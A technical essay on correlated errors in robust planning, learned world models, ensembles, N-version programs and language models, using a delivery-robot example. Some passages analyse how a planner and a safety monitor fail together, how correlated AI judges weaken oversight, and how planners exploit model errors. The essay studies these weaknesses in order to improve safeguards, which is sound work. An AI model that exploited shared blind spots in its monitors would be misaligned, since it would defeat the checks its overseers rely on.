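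The population model of Petrik and Russell comes closest to a test of a common-cause error. An overestimate of how well the treatment works would make the model too optimistic at every population size where the manager applies it. The worst errors would then occur together, and the product set may overstate the danger very little. The violation rate was still 0%, but the union bound alone could explain that. If all the errors rise and fall together, the whole guarantee might fail only as often as the set for a single state-action pair, which is 0.125% of the time. At that rate, 100 repetitions would show no failures 88% of the time. The 0% rate is therefore compatible with bounds that are much too conservative in RiverSwim and only modestly so in the population model.

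Petrik and Russell also deliberately excluded two common sources of shared error. They gave every state the same number of observations, so no region of the state space lacked data. They used only problems small enough to list every state in a table, to keep approximation errors from distorting the results. In larger problems, an agent has to estimate many states with one approximate function, so an error in that function can affect all of them.

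The Cart-Pole experiment by Behzadian and colleagues relies on an approximation that could be wrong in many states at once. They recorded 100 episodes, fitted one linear model to the motion, generated artificial data from that model, and grouped the results into 200 states. The ambiguity sets reflect only how many artificial observations each state received, so generating more would shrink the sets without making the linear model more accurate. The paper does not report running the policy on the real Cart-Pole dynamics, which would have shown whether the guarantee of 8.3 held.

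The shared factors in Goyal and Grand-Clément's random models are hard to interpret. As printed, their formula requires changes to the probabilities that are never negative and add up to zero, so it allows only the nominal model. Their program must have done something else, since the returns do vary. The average return is much higher under shared factors, 98.66 against 82.08, but this may mean only that those models stayed closer to the nominal one. An average also doesn't show the main effect of a shared error, which is to make very good and very bad outcomes more frequent.

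The example with states A and B shows how much the violation rate can depend on this part of the design. The separate sets gave a bound of 0.215 however the two success probabilities were linked. This bound never fails if the probabilities are opposite, fails once in 800 cases if they are independent, and fails once in 40 if they are equal. In an experiment with 100 repetitions, the bound would most likely never fail if the errors are independent, but would fail two or three times if they are equal.

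## Do learned models make the same errors in many situations?

In most published tests, the experimenters determined how errors were correlated when they chose their random models. A real learned model's errors depend instead on its training data and architecture. Recent measurements suggest that these errors are often systematic, though few studies record their direction.

How one model's errors in different states combine matters for a bound on one agent's return. The errors can add up, as when the model is too optimistic in most of the states that the policy visits. They can also offset one another or be statistically independent. Many studies instead compare several models in the same situation, which tests whether a second model would reveal the first one's error but not how one model's errors combine.

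### One function for every state

A model in table form has a separate estimate for each state and action, so unrepresentative trial runs in the front room don't affect the delivery robot's estimate for the back room. For larger problems, researchers fit one function, usually a neural network, to all the data. Each training example changes weights that the network also uses for similar states. This lets the network make predictions for states it has never seen, but it also causes similar errors in similar states.

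Suppose the robot predicts slipperiness from the thickness of the polish, using a straight line fitted to data from rooms where the thickness ranges from 3 to 7. The line is right at the average thickness of 5, but its slope is 0.02 too shallow. A floor with thickness 7 is then 0.04 more slippery than predicted and one with thickness 3 is 0.04 less slippery, so the errors roughly offset if the robot crosses both. In a new wing where the thickness ranges from 8 to 10, the same slope error makes the robot underestimate the slipperiness of every floor by 0.06 to 0.10, so the errors add up.

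A missing variable can also cause errors in many states. In *Nothing to Disagree About*, Khan and Šiljak (2026) studied a world model, a learned model that a planner uses to predict the results of its actions. The model predicts how camera images change as a pusher moves a T-shaped block, and friction was the same throughout its training data. When they made the floor slippery, so that the block kept sliding after a push, the error in the block's predicted position rose to 2.8 times its usual size. They then replaced the earlier images in the model's input with copies of the current one, which removed every sign of motion. This changed the prediction error by less than 3%, so the model had made almost no use of the block's motion and was likely to go wrong wherever the block slid. They don't report the direction of the errors, but a model that ignores sliding will usually predict too short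 a slide. Such errors add up if the reward depends on how far the block travels.

In *Learning from World Feedback*, Wang (2026) measured the shared part of the error for a pendulum whose damping varies between episodes and is hidden from the model. The shared part of the squared error was larger than the part that differed in every pair of states, with a ratio of 3.1 for a recurrent network and 6.6 for a simpler one. The simpler network's squared error was eight times as large, yet planners did about equally well with both. Wang's explanation is that a planner only has to rank its candidate plans, and an error that shifts every plan's predicted return equally leaves the ranking unchanged. The predicted return is still wrong by the full shift, which matters for a guarantee.

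*When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning* (Min, Li and colleagues, 2026) tried 300 action sequences from each starting state and split the model's error into a part common to all the sequences and a part specific to each. The common part was larger in 14 of 16 combinations of model and task. In six of those 14, correcting only the specific part improved the ranking of plans more than correcting only the common part, even though it left more total error. But in a separate test with another model, correcting the common part helped more on two tasks, possibly because these planners score a plan by its squared distance from the goal. If the goal is at 0 and two plans really end at −1 and 2, the first is better, but a common error of −1 puts them at −2 and 1 and makes the second look better. These results concern links between errors for actions from the same state, which an s-rectangular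 set can represent. They don't show that errors in different states are linked.

### Small errors over many steps

A planner looks far ahead by feeding each prediction back into the model, so later predictions start from a slightly wrong state. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) gives this as one reason why locally accurate models still fail over long horizons. Position errors of 1 cm per step add up to 1 m after 100 steps if they are all in the same direction, but typically to about 10 cm if they are unrelated.

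How errors accumulate also depends on the system's own behaviour. If the system shrinks any displacement by 10% per step, the total from a constant error of 1 cm per step levels off at 10 cm. If it enlarges displacements by 10% per step, the total exceeds a kilometre after 100 steps. *Investigating Compounding Prediction Errors in Learned Dynamics Models* (Lambert and Pister, 2022) found that the system's dynamics affected the shape and size of these errors most strongly. The error in the total reward can grow with the square of the number of steps, according to a bound in *Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models* (2026).

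Correlated errors in a long prediction do not prove that the one-step errors are linked. Even when the one-step errors are unrelated, the position error after 100 steps includes the error after 50, so the two have a correlation of 0.71.

*Clean Forcing* (2026) tested three video-generation models by comparing each model's predictions from the same state, first given clean earlier frames and then given frames it had generated itself. About 95% of the squared difference between the two predictions was the same whatever random noise was used. Averaging repeated runs would therefore barely reduce this error, but the test does not establish whether different scenes share it.

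Systematic errors can still offset each other. *LeHami* (2026) breaks down the prediction errors for two simple mechanical systems. For a mass on a spring, two standard predictors followed the motion closely, with correlations of 0.95 and 0.98, but predicted swings that were too small. This accounted for 79% and 83% of their squared position error. Such a prediction is too far left when the mass is on the right and too far right when it is on the left. These errors offset each other if the reward rises steadily from left to right, but add up if the reward depends on the distance from the centre. For a pendulum, 98% of one standard predictor's error came from lost correlation with the true motion. That looks more like unrelated errors, although slightly wrong timing would also reduce the correlation.

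### Optimistic and pessimistic errors

In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) trained recurrent world models, like those in the Dreamer family of agents, on four simulated control tasks. When the models started in unfamiliar states, their imagined trajectories drifted towards familiar states even where the real system behaved differently. If the familiar states were also highly rewarded, the models overestimated the return. Errors from many starting states are then all optimistic, and they add up. Berger and colleagues caution that their plots of the drift are observations, not definitive findings.

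Errors that share a direction can also be pessimistic. According to *Dreamer-SAC* (2026), a world model for driving gave too much probability to very negative rewards, such as those for collisions or leaving the road. *Not All Errors Matter* (Wang, Fan and Huang, 2026) also found systematic bias on rare events that are critical for decisions. Across its 55 gridworld models, total prediction error was only weakly related to planning success, so a model with low average error may still make the errors that matter most.

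Even when a model's errors are unrelated, planning can select ones that mostly have the same sign. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a policy which searches for high predicted returns can exploit a model's mistakes. Suppose each of 100 states offers ten equally good actions, whose estimated values have unrelated errors with standard deviation s. The action that looks best in a state does so only because its error is the highest, and its value is overestimated by 1.54s on average. With equal weights, the overestimates for the chosen actions total about 154s, while the errors for a policy fixed in advance would typically total about 10s. The errors for the chosen actions are still statistically independent, but most of them are overestimates.

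### Do the members of an ensemble err together?

An ensemble is a group of models trained for the same task. *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (2018) helped establish the use of neural network ensembles for planning, and many later methods treat the spread of the members' predictions as a measure of uncertainty. The members often share their architecture and most of their data. An error common to all of them shifts every prediction equally and leaves the spread unchanged. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) formalizes this argument for panels of AI judges and concludes that, without further assumptions, only an outside reference can reveal a shared error.

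Singh (2026), in *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*, compared the spread of predictions with the actual error in ensembles of world models of a four-legged robot. If five members had unrelated errors, the squared error of their average prediction would be about a fifth of the squared spread. Instead, it was larger than the squared spread in every ensemble. The last column of the table gives the correlation between members' errors that this would imply if all errors were the same size and every pair of members were equally correlated.

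| Ensemble of five | Squared one-step error divided by squared spread | Implied correlation between members' errors |
|---|---|---|
| Published model, most weights shared | 174 | 0.99 |
| Retrained, most weights shared | 7.6 | 0.9 |
| Trained independently | 2.6 | 0.7 |

Some of this shared error may come from random variation in the robot's motion that no model could predict. The last two rows also come from only four independent trajectories. Still, sharing weights seems to explain only part of the shared error, because the independently trained members also erred together.

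The ensemble's spread was more useful for finding the larger errors than for judging their size. Over 100 steps, its rank correlation with the published model's error was 0.90, but only 4.6% of the true values fell within one standard deviation of the prediction, against 68% expected for normally distributed errors. One reason is that the published code gives every member the ensemble's average prediction as its next input, so their differences cannot build up from step to step. When Singh let each member continue from its own predictions, the share within one standard deviation rose to 33%.

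Ensembles estimate uncertainty better in some settings. *Conservative Bayesian Model-Based Value Expansion for Offline Policy Optimization* (2022) acknowledges that some correlation between members may be inevitable, but reports well-calibrated uncertainty from an ensemble of 20. Disagreement seems to track error more closely in familiar situations. In *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (2026), the rank correlation between the two was 0.68 for behaviour close to the training data and 0.03 for random actions.

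Khan and Šiljak's three models failed in the same way. On the slippery floor, their error nearly tripled while their disagreement fell by 23%, yet a harmless change in lighting raised their disagreement by 13%. Khan and Šiljak doubt that a more varied ensemble would help if every model in it ignores the block's motion.

### Programs that failed on the same inputs

Engineers faced a similar problem with redundant software. In N-version programming, several teams each write a program from the same specification, and the system runs all the versions and takes a majority vote. The strongest argument for its reliability assumes that the versions fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, with results they first presented in 1985. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote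 a program to decide whether to launch a missile interceptor. Each program had to pass 200 test cases before the researchers ran it on a million random ones. *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1990) reports that the programs were individually very reliable but failed together much more often than independence would predict.

Programs can fail on the same input without containing the same mistake. Suppose 1% of inputs are hard, and each program fails on its own random tenth of the hard inputs and on no easy ones. Each program then fails on one input in 1,000. If the failures were independent across all inputs, two programs would both fail on one input in a million. They actually both fail on one in 10,000, because all their failures fall on the hard inputs.

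Proponents of N-version programming objected that the students had not followed the strict development process the method requires. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused their critics of making inaccurate statements about the experiment, which had tested only whether failures were statistically independent. Two decades later, in *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming*, Cai, Lyu and Vouk still called the question of correlated faults debatable.

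In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI agents in three programming languages. At least two programs failed together on 429 of the million inputs, compared with 115 expected under independence. The researchers traced many of these failures to difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification. Voting still reduced the average number of failures from 387 for single programs to 131 for groups of three, but independence would imply only about 0.3 per group. The count of 429 understates the problem because a large share of the programs failed at once on many of those inputs.

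These studies are evidence that different programs share failures. They record only whether an output is wrong, so they cannot distinguish errors that add up from errors that cancel. Tests also have limited power to establish independence when failures are extremely rare. Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at the reliability that life-critical systems need.

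### Language models and agreement by chance

Two accurate language models agree on most questions because both are usually right, so researchers looking for shared errors have to compare the models' agreement with what chance would produce. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong. On a leaderboard with 71 models and three wrong options per question, the models' wrong answers matched 60% of the time, compared with a third by chance. On another with 349 models and usually nine wrong options, they matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies.

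Another approach uses all the questions and corrects for accuracy. If two unrelated models are each right 90% of the time, both are right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, so the expected overlap $c_{\text{exp}}$ is 82%. If the observed overlap $c_{\text{obs}}$ is 91%, their similarity beyond chance is

$$\kappa=\frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}}=\frac{0.91-0.82}{1-0.82}=0.5$$

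A value of 0 means no more overlap than expected by chance, and 1 means complete overlap. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, refined this measure by using the probability each model assigns to every option, so that two different wrong answers count as disagreement. Among 130 models, the more accurate ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers.

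Neither baseline accounts for misleading options or hard questions, which can make unrelated models fail together, just as hard inputs can make programs fail together. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) reports that differences in difficulty and accuracy alone predict 3.8 to 11.2 times as many joint errors as assuming independence does. Goel and colleagues found that models were only slightly more similar on harder questions, so difficulty probably doesn't explain why more capable models make more similar mistakes.

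Shared errors also limit the value of asking several models. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. Using models from different developers helps somewhat. *Hidden Clones* (2026) found that vision-language models' results had an average correlation of 0.67 within a family and 0.53 across families, and estimated that 17 models are worth fewer than three independent voters. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026), choosing varied models reduced wrong answers from 15.4 to 14.4 per 100.

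Numerical estimates also show whether an error is too high or too low. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) compares 15 models on rough estimates of unknown quantities. Two models' average errors on the same item had a correlation of 0.64 to 0.67 by measures that limit the influence of extreme items, so the models tended to be too high or too low on the same items. Repeated answers from one model varied independently around its average error, so asking it again would not remove that error. A wrong answer key would also make all the models appear to err in the same direction.

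*Wrong Together* (2026), in which language models simulated users from different countries, is the study closest to a test across situations. For each question, the researchers calculated the models' average error in seven countries and subtracted it from the models' estimates for other countries. This reduced the average error from 0.194 to 0.129, while subtracting an average error calculated on unrelated questions increased it to 0.246. Errors on the same question therefore tended to be in the same direction across countries, but they did not carry over to unrelated questions.

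Evidence from question answering applies only partly to an agent that acts over many steps. An agent's mistakes change which states it reaches, unlike wrong answers on a benchmark, which do not change the next question. Benchmarks also usually count every question equally, whereas an error's effect on the agent's return depends on how often the agent visits the state and how much is at stake there. Similarity between models matters less when an agent relies on only one model, unless a second model checks its work.

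*Smart Alone, Blind Together* includes a sequential task, the cooperative card game Hanabi, where a team loses a life for each bad play. If the models' misreadings of their teammates were independent, a team with five lives would benefit from using those readings once they were right 62% of the time. If every observer made the same misreading, the threshold would be 73%. With one life, the threshold was about 85% in both cases.

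## When does the bound miss the danger?

A worst-case bound is reliable if the ambiguity set contains the true model. A rectangular set allows every combination of errors, but only within the range the engineer has chosen for each one. A common-cause error can make many of these ranges wrong at once, and then even a rectangular set, the most conservative shape, can give a false guarantee.

The polish made the bound false by raising the slipperiness of both of the delivery robot's floors to 0.4, when the set stopped at 0.3. But the bound can still hold when the true model is outside the set. With a slipperiness of 0.35 in the front room and 0.2 in the back, driving fast returns 46.8, still above the guarantee of 44.1, because the back floor is better than its worst case. Errors can offset each other like this if they are unrelated, but not if one cause has made every floor worse than its range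 allows.

Many papers assume coverage. *Online Robust Planning under Model Uncertainty* (2025), for example, assumes a limit on how far the true transition probabilities can be from the estimated ones. Limits derived from data, like those of Petrik and Russell, can fail if a faulty sensor or the way people collected the data distorts the records.

### A thousand runs that count as 92

Suppose the engineer has 1,000 fast trial runs in one room, 100 on each of ten days, and damp weather makes the floor more slippery on some days than on others. Runs on the same day then tend to turn out alike. Let σ² be the variance of a single outcome and ρ the correlation between two outcomes from the same day, and suppose that different days are unrelated. With G groups of m runs, the variance of the average is

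$$\frac{\sigma^2}{Gm}\big[1+(m-1)\rho\big]$$

The first factor is the variance for independent runs. The bracketed factor, called the design effect, appears because each run shares its day with m − 1 others, each of which adds a covariance of ρσ². According to *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research*, most within-group correlations in practice lie between 0 and 0.20.

With a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 99 × 0.1 = 10.9. The 1,000 runs give as much information as about 92 independent runs, so an interval sized for 1,000 independent runs is √10.9, or about 3.3, times too narrow. If the robot toppled in a fifth of the runs, the engineer would calculate a 95% interval from 0.175 to 0.225 instead of one from about 0.12 to 0.28. Intervals calculated this way contain the true average only about 45% of the time.

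More runs on the same ten days would hardly help. *The Critical Horizon* (2026) shows that when simulations are repeated from the same starting points, the effective sample size cannot exceed the number of groups divided by ρ. Here that limit is 100. With 10,000 runs for each day, the effective sample size would still be just under 100, and an interval that treats the runs as independent would be 32 times too narrow.

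Corrections of this size occur in real data. *Mismeasuring the Life of a Line of Code* (2026) describes an analysis of how long lines of code survive. The analysis at first treated hundreds of thousands of lines as independent, although they came from little more than a hundred projects. Allowing for correlation within each project made the confidence intervals 2.4 to 19 times as wide. One effect's p-value rose from below 10⁻¹⁰⁰ to 0.22 after this and another correction.

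Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Generalized Fitted Q-Iteration with Clustered Data* that reinforcement learning algorithms also usually assume independent observations. In their example, a study of app messages sent to medical interns, interns at the same institution share a curriculum and working conditions, so their data are correlated. Standard algorithms still find the best policy with enough data, but they use the data less efficiently. Accounting for the correlation halved the lost reward on average. But the theory requires the shared shocks to be independent over time, so it doesn't cover a persistent influence such as a damp season, which acts as a hidden part of the state.

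### A bias that more data cannot remove

Correlated data make an interval too narrow, but adding new days eventually brings the estimate to the right value. A measurement bias b stays however many runs the engineer adds, because the mean squared error of the estimate is

$$b^2+\frac{\sigma^2}{n}$$

and only the second term shrinks.

Suppose the true slipperiness is 0.2, but the robot's fall sensor misses a quarter of the falls, so the recorded rate is close to 0.15. The table shows how an ordinary 95% interval changes as independent runs accumulate.

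| Runs | Typical interval | Chance that it contains 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.08 to 0.22 | 71% |
| 400 | 0.115 to 0.185 | 20% |
| 1,000 | 0.128 to 0.172 | 0.7% |
| 10,000 | 0.143 to 0.157 | practically zero |

The set shrinks around the wrong centre. The same sensor also records the falls in every other room. In a building with ten such rooms and 1,000 runs in each, the true value lies outside all ten intervals 93% of the time.

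Surveys of vaccination against COVID-19 showed the same effect on a large scale. *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake*, by Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, examined a survey with about 250,000 responses a week. By the end of May 2021, that survey's estimate of uptake was 70%, while the official figure was 53%, according to the Harvard Gazette's *Vaccination surveys fell victim to big data paradox Harvard researchers say* (2021). *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data*, by Yang, Dempsey and colleagues (2024), found an average error of 37 percentage points in a survey in India with about 25,000 responses a week. A random sample of two people would have been about as accurate. The Indian survey estimated changes over time more accurately, because much of the bias cancels in a comparison. Bias can cancel in the same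 way when a planner ranks plans.

Bias can also come from how actions were chosen during data collection. Suppose the floor is damp on half of all days, with a slipperiness of 0.3, and dry on the other half, with 0.1. A human operator drives the robot fast on 80% of dry days and 20% of damp ones. The recorded toppling rate is then 0.14 for fast driving and 0.13 for slow driving, although the averages over all days are 0.20 and 0.10. If the log omits dampness, slowing down appears almost useless.

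*Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Under Confounding* (Venkatesh and Malikopoulos, 2025) describes ordinary model learning as fundamentally inconsistent in such cases, so it can settle on the wrong model however much data it has. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that a learner with only the log cannot detect the bias until it tries the actions itself. The robot's engineer can detect it, because slow driving is known to halve the risk of toppling, but the rates of 0.14 and 0.13 are nearly equal.

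### Can the slack absorb the error?

Defenders of rectangular sets can reply that the bound usually has slack. RSVF, Petrik and Russell's method, relies on the fact that a bound can hold even if the true model lies outside the set. Slack in one state can also make up for a shortfall in another.

We can test this reply with a hundred equally weighted states, each with a recorded toppling rate of about 0.15 and a true rate of 0.2. The sampling errors are independent, with standard deviation s, and the set allows each error to be up to 1.645s in the harmful direction. To first order, the bound fails if the total error exceeds 164.5s. The shared bias adds 100 × 0.05 = 5 to the total, and the sampling errors add noise with standard deviation 10s. The next table compares this case with that of a single state.

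| Runs per state | Shared bias, in units of s | Bound false, one state | Bound false, 100 states |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.0 | 26% | practically never |
| 100 | 1.4 | 40% | 0.7% |
| 150 | 1.7 | 53% | 76% |
| 200 | 2.0 | 63% | over 99.9% |

So the reply is right when data are scarce. With 100 runs per state, the slack absorbs a bias that would often make the bound for a single state false. But the slack shrinks as the data grow and the bias does not, so doubling the data turns a bound that almost always holds into one that almost always fails. Widening the sets with a union bound over the hundred states would only delay this change until about 500 runs per state.

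The same calculation works for correlated data. Suppose each state has 1,000 runs over ten days with a within-day correlation of 0.1, and the engineer treats the runs as independent. The errors are then 3.3 times as large as assumed. If damp days differ from state to state, the errors in different states are still unrelated, and the slack absorbs them, so the bound fails less than once in a million cases. If the same weather affects every floor equally, the errors in different states have a correlation of about 0.92, and the bound fails about 30% of the time. The slack comes from assuming that all the errors reach their limits together, so it offers little protection when they do move together.

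### Searching for a policy selects optimistic errors

If the set contains the true model, its bound holds for every policy, including the one the planner selects. Otherwise the bound is not guaranteed, and the planner tends to choose policies that pass through states where the model is too optimistic, just as it tends to choose overestimated actions within a state.

Suppose ten policies have the same true value, visit different states and have unrelated errors. The engineer computes a 95% lower limit for each from grouped data, with standard errors 3.3 times too small. For a policy chosen in advance, the limit exceeds the true value 31% of the time. The highest of the ten limits does so 97.5% of the time. Even with correct standard errors, the highest limit would be too high 40% of the time, because each limit doesn't account for choosing among ten policies. If all ten policies shared exactly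 the same error, choosing the highest limit would not raise the failure rate, which would stay at 31% with the understated standard errors and 5% with the correct ones.

Statisticians call this the optimiser's curse. Li, Kuhn and Sutter (2025), in *Towards Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning*, explain that with limited data only deliberately pessimistic estimates can reduce it. They construct a coupled set that gives the least pessimistic estimate whose probability of failure still falls at a chosen rate as data accumulate. The method works with a single long record of correlated states, but the transition probabilities must depend only on the listed states and actions, which rules out hidden weather.

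Planners exploit learned models to varying degrees in practice. In *Learning in Dreams, Winning in Reality* (2026), a policy trained entirely inside a learned model of a ten-hero battle game won 70.2% of its real games on one side of the map. Heroes died 2.4 times less often in the model than in the real game. When the policy exploited the model's errors, it learned to stop fighting and won fewer real games, but no measurement inside the model revealed this. *GroundedDream* (2026) reports that two robot world models overestimated success, especially for weaker policies. One likely reason is that models trained mostly on successful demonstrations have little data on what happens when a policy goes wrong.

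Other results are less alarming. *Dream-MPC* (2026) found only small differences between predicted and actual returns on one simulated control task, probably because the planner looked only a few steps ahead and replanned at every step. In *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026), every planner overestimated its return by about 2 points at the shortest planning horizon, and a planner that followed gradients through the model did not overestimate more than one that sampled plans at random. The paper attributes this shared overestimate to a value estimate that was designed to be high. However, *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves that a model with low prediction error can still rank policies in the wrong order, so accurate predictions do not rule out harmful selection.

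*Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (Rhee, 2026) shows selection and shared bias together in treatment policies trained on the records of 44,894 stroke patients. The value estimates from training were 5 to 131 times those from a separate evaluation of the finished policies. That evaluation still favoured one learned policy over the physicians' choices, by 0.0101 (p = 0.0002). But the reward was the patient's condition after three months, which depends heavily on how ill the patient was at the start. After Rhee subtracted the part of the reward that the initial condition predicted, the advantage fell to 0.0025 (p = 0.291). A standard check for hidden confounding had not detected this bias because the bias entered through the reward.

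### Multiplying failure rates

Engineers also rely on independence when they combine safeguards. Suppose the robot's planner and a separate monitor each miss 1% of dangerous situations. If the misses are independent, both safeguards miss the same danger in 0.01% of cases. With a miss rate p for each and a correlation ρ between misses, the joint rate is

$$p^2+\rho\,p(1-p)$$

If a planner and a monitor each miss 1% of dangers and their errors are independent, both miss the same danger 0.01% of the time. At a correlation of 0.3, this joint rate is about 0.31%, or 31 times as high, and the monitor misses 31% of the dangers that the planner misses. Even a correlation of 0.01 roughly doubles the joint rate.

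In ordinary worst-case planning, letting errors vary freely makes the bound more cautious. Multiplying failure rates, however, assumes statistical independence, so it underestimates the risk if failures are positively correlated. Deviation budgets fail for the same reason when errors share a common cause.

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, examine whether methods for making AI systems safe would fail together. Ten methods that each fail with probability 0.1 will all fail in one case in ten billion if their failures are independent, and in one case in ten if the failures are perfectly correlated. From a theoretical comparison of seven methods, Dung and Mai tentatively conclude that the methods share many ways of failing, though they also differ in some respects.

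Redundancy can still be worthwhile. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites an experiment by Nogueira and coauthors in which a majority vote of five AI-written programs improved reliability less than half as much as it would have if the programs' errors had been independent. In the missile-interceptor experiment by Ron and colleagues, 11,844 of the 17,296 possible groups of three programs made no errors on a million inputs.

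Testing can show whether a high correlation is plausible. If the robot's two safeguards had a correlation of 0.3, the chance of completing 1,000 dangerous test situations without a joint miss would be less than 5%. Showing with 95% confidence that the joint miss rate is no higher than 0.01% takes about 30,000 such situations without a joint miss. The tests also have to include the common cause of failure. If both safeguards use the same camera and it works throughout the tests, the results provide little evidence about what happens when it fails.

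### Wider sets, grouped data and outside checks

The simplest remedy is to widen the set, and past measurements give some idea of how much. Bailey (2017), in *Not Normal*, compared 41,000 published measurements of 3,200 quantities in medicine, physics and other fields. If the stated uncertainties were right and errors were normal, 95% of differences between two measurements would lie within 1.96 combined standard uncertainties. Covering 95% of the differences actually took 3.5 combined standard uncertainties in medicine and 9.0 in comparisons between laboratories, so intervals would need to be 1.8 to 4.6 times as wide.

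Multiplying the width does not correct for bias, though. With 10,000 runs from the faulty fall sensor, an interval 4.6 times as wide as usual still reaches only about 0.18. The set needs an allowance that does not shrink as the data grow. *A unified decision model for Bayesian ambiguity and non-affine statistics* (2026) likewise uses a separate robustness term to handle a wrong model, because Bayesian sets contract as the posterior becomes more certain.

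A permanent allowance can make decisions too conservative. Dellaporta, O'Hara and Damoulas (2025), in *Decision Making under Model Misspecification*, note that this happens when a set around a wrong model is stretched until it contains the truth. They instead move the centre of the set, using a form of Bayesian inference that is less sensitive to a wrong model. Their method outperformed alternatives on stock-ordering and investment problems with misspecified models. Because it still learns from the data, it could not correct a sensor that distorts every observation in the same way.

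An explicit bias term is more precise if the engineer knows something about the cause. Suppose the fall sensor misses an unknown share of topples between 0 and 30%, the same in both rooms, and there is enough data to make sampling error negligible. A recorded rate of 0.15 then means a true slipperiness between 0.15 and 0.214. Driving fast throughout guarantees 55.6 points, just below the true return of 57.6, while a planner that ignored the missed topples would calculate 65.0. As with equally slippery floors, treating the two rooms as independent doesn't make the bound more conservative here. But the range of 0 to 30% has to come from outside the data. For hidden causes such as dampness, Venkatesh and Malikopoulos use proxy variables, observable quantities related to the cause. Their correction works only if the proxies carry enough information about the cause.

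For correlated data, the engineer can resample whole groups. *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (2025), a study of language models, draws original test examples at random with replacement and keeps all the variants of each one. The robot's engineer would draw days instead of runs. With only ten days, however, a nominal 95% interval from this method includes the true value only about 90% of the time. The groups also have to be large enough to contain the correlation, because the usual correction for grouped data allows any correlation within a group but assumes none between groups (*Matters Arising*, 2025). In a simulation based on US counties, *Using Multiple Outcomes to Adjust Standard Errors for Spatial Correlation* (2025) found that ignoring correlation gave standard errors half as large as they should have been, and that grouping counties by state gave standard errors only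 about 55% as large as they should have been. Regrouping also cannot reveal a bias that is the same in every group.

Finding that kind of bias takes data from another source. A person who watched a fresh set of runs and compared the toppling rate with the sensor's 0.15 would need about 500 runs for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They would need far fewer runs if they watched the same ones as the sensor. The chance that the sensor misses no topples in 100 runs is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 0.6%, so the observer would almost certainly catch at least one miss.

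The second source must not share the fault, and nobody can vary every condition that might matter. Bailey describes how physicists at a large particle collider measured the mass of the Z boson for years without knowing that local trains affected their results. Leakage current from the railway flowed through the vacuum pipe and changed the collider's magnetic field. The physicists discovered this only after improved monitoring showed unexpected variations in the field.
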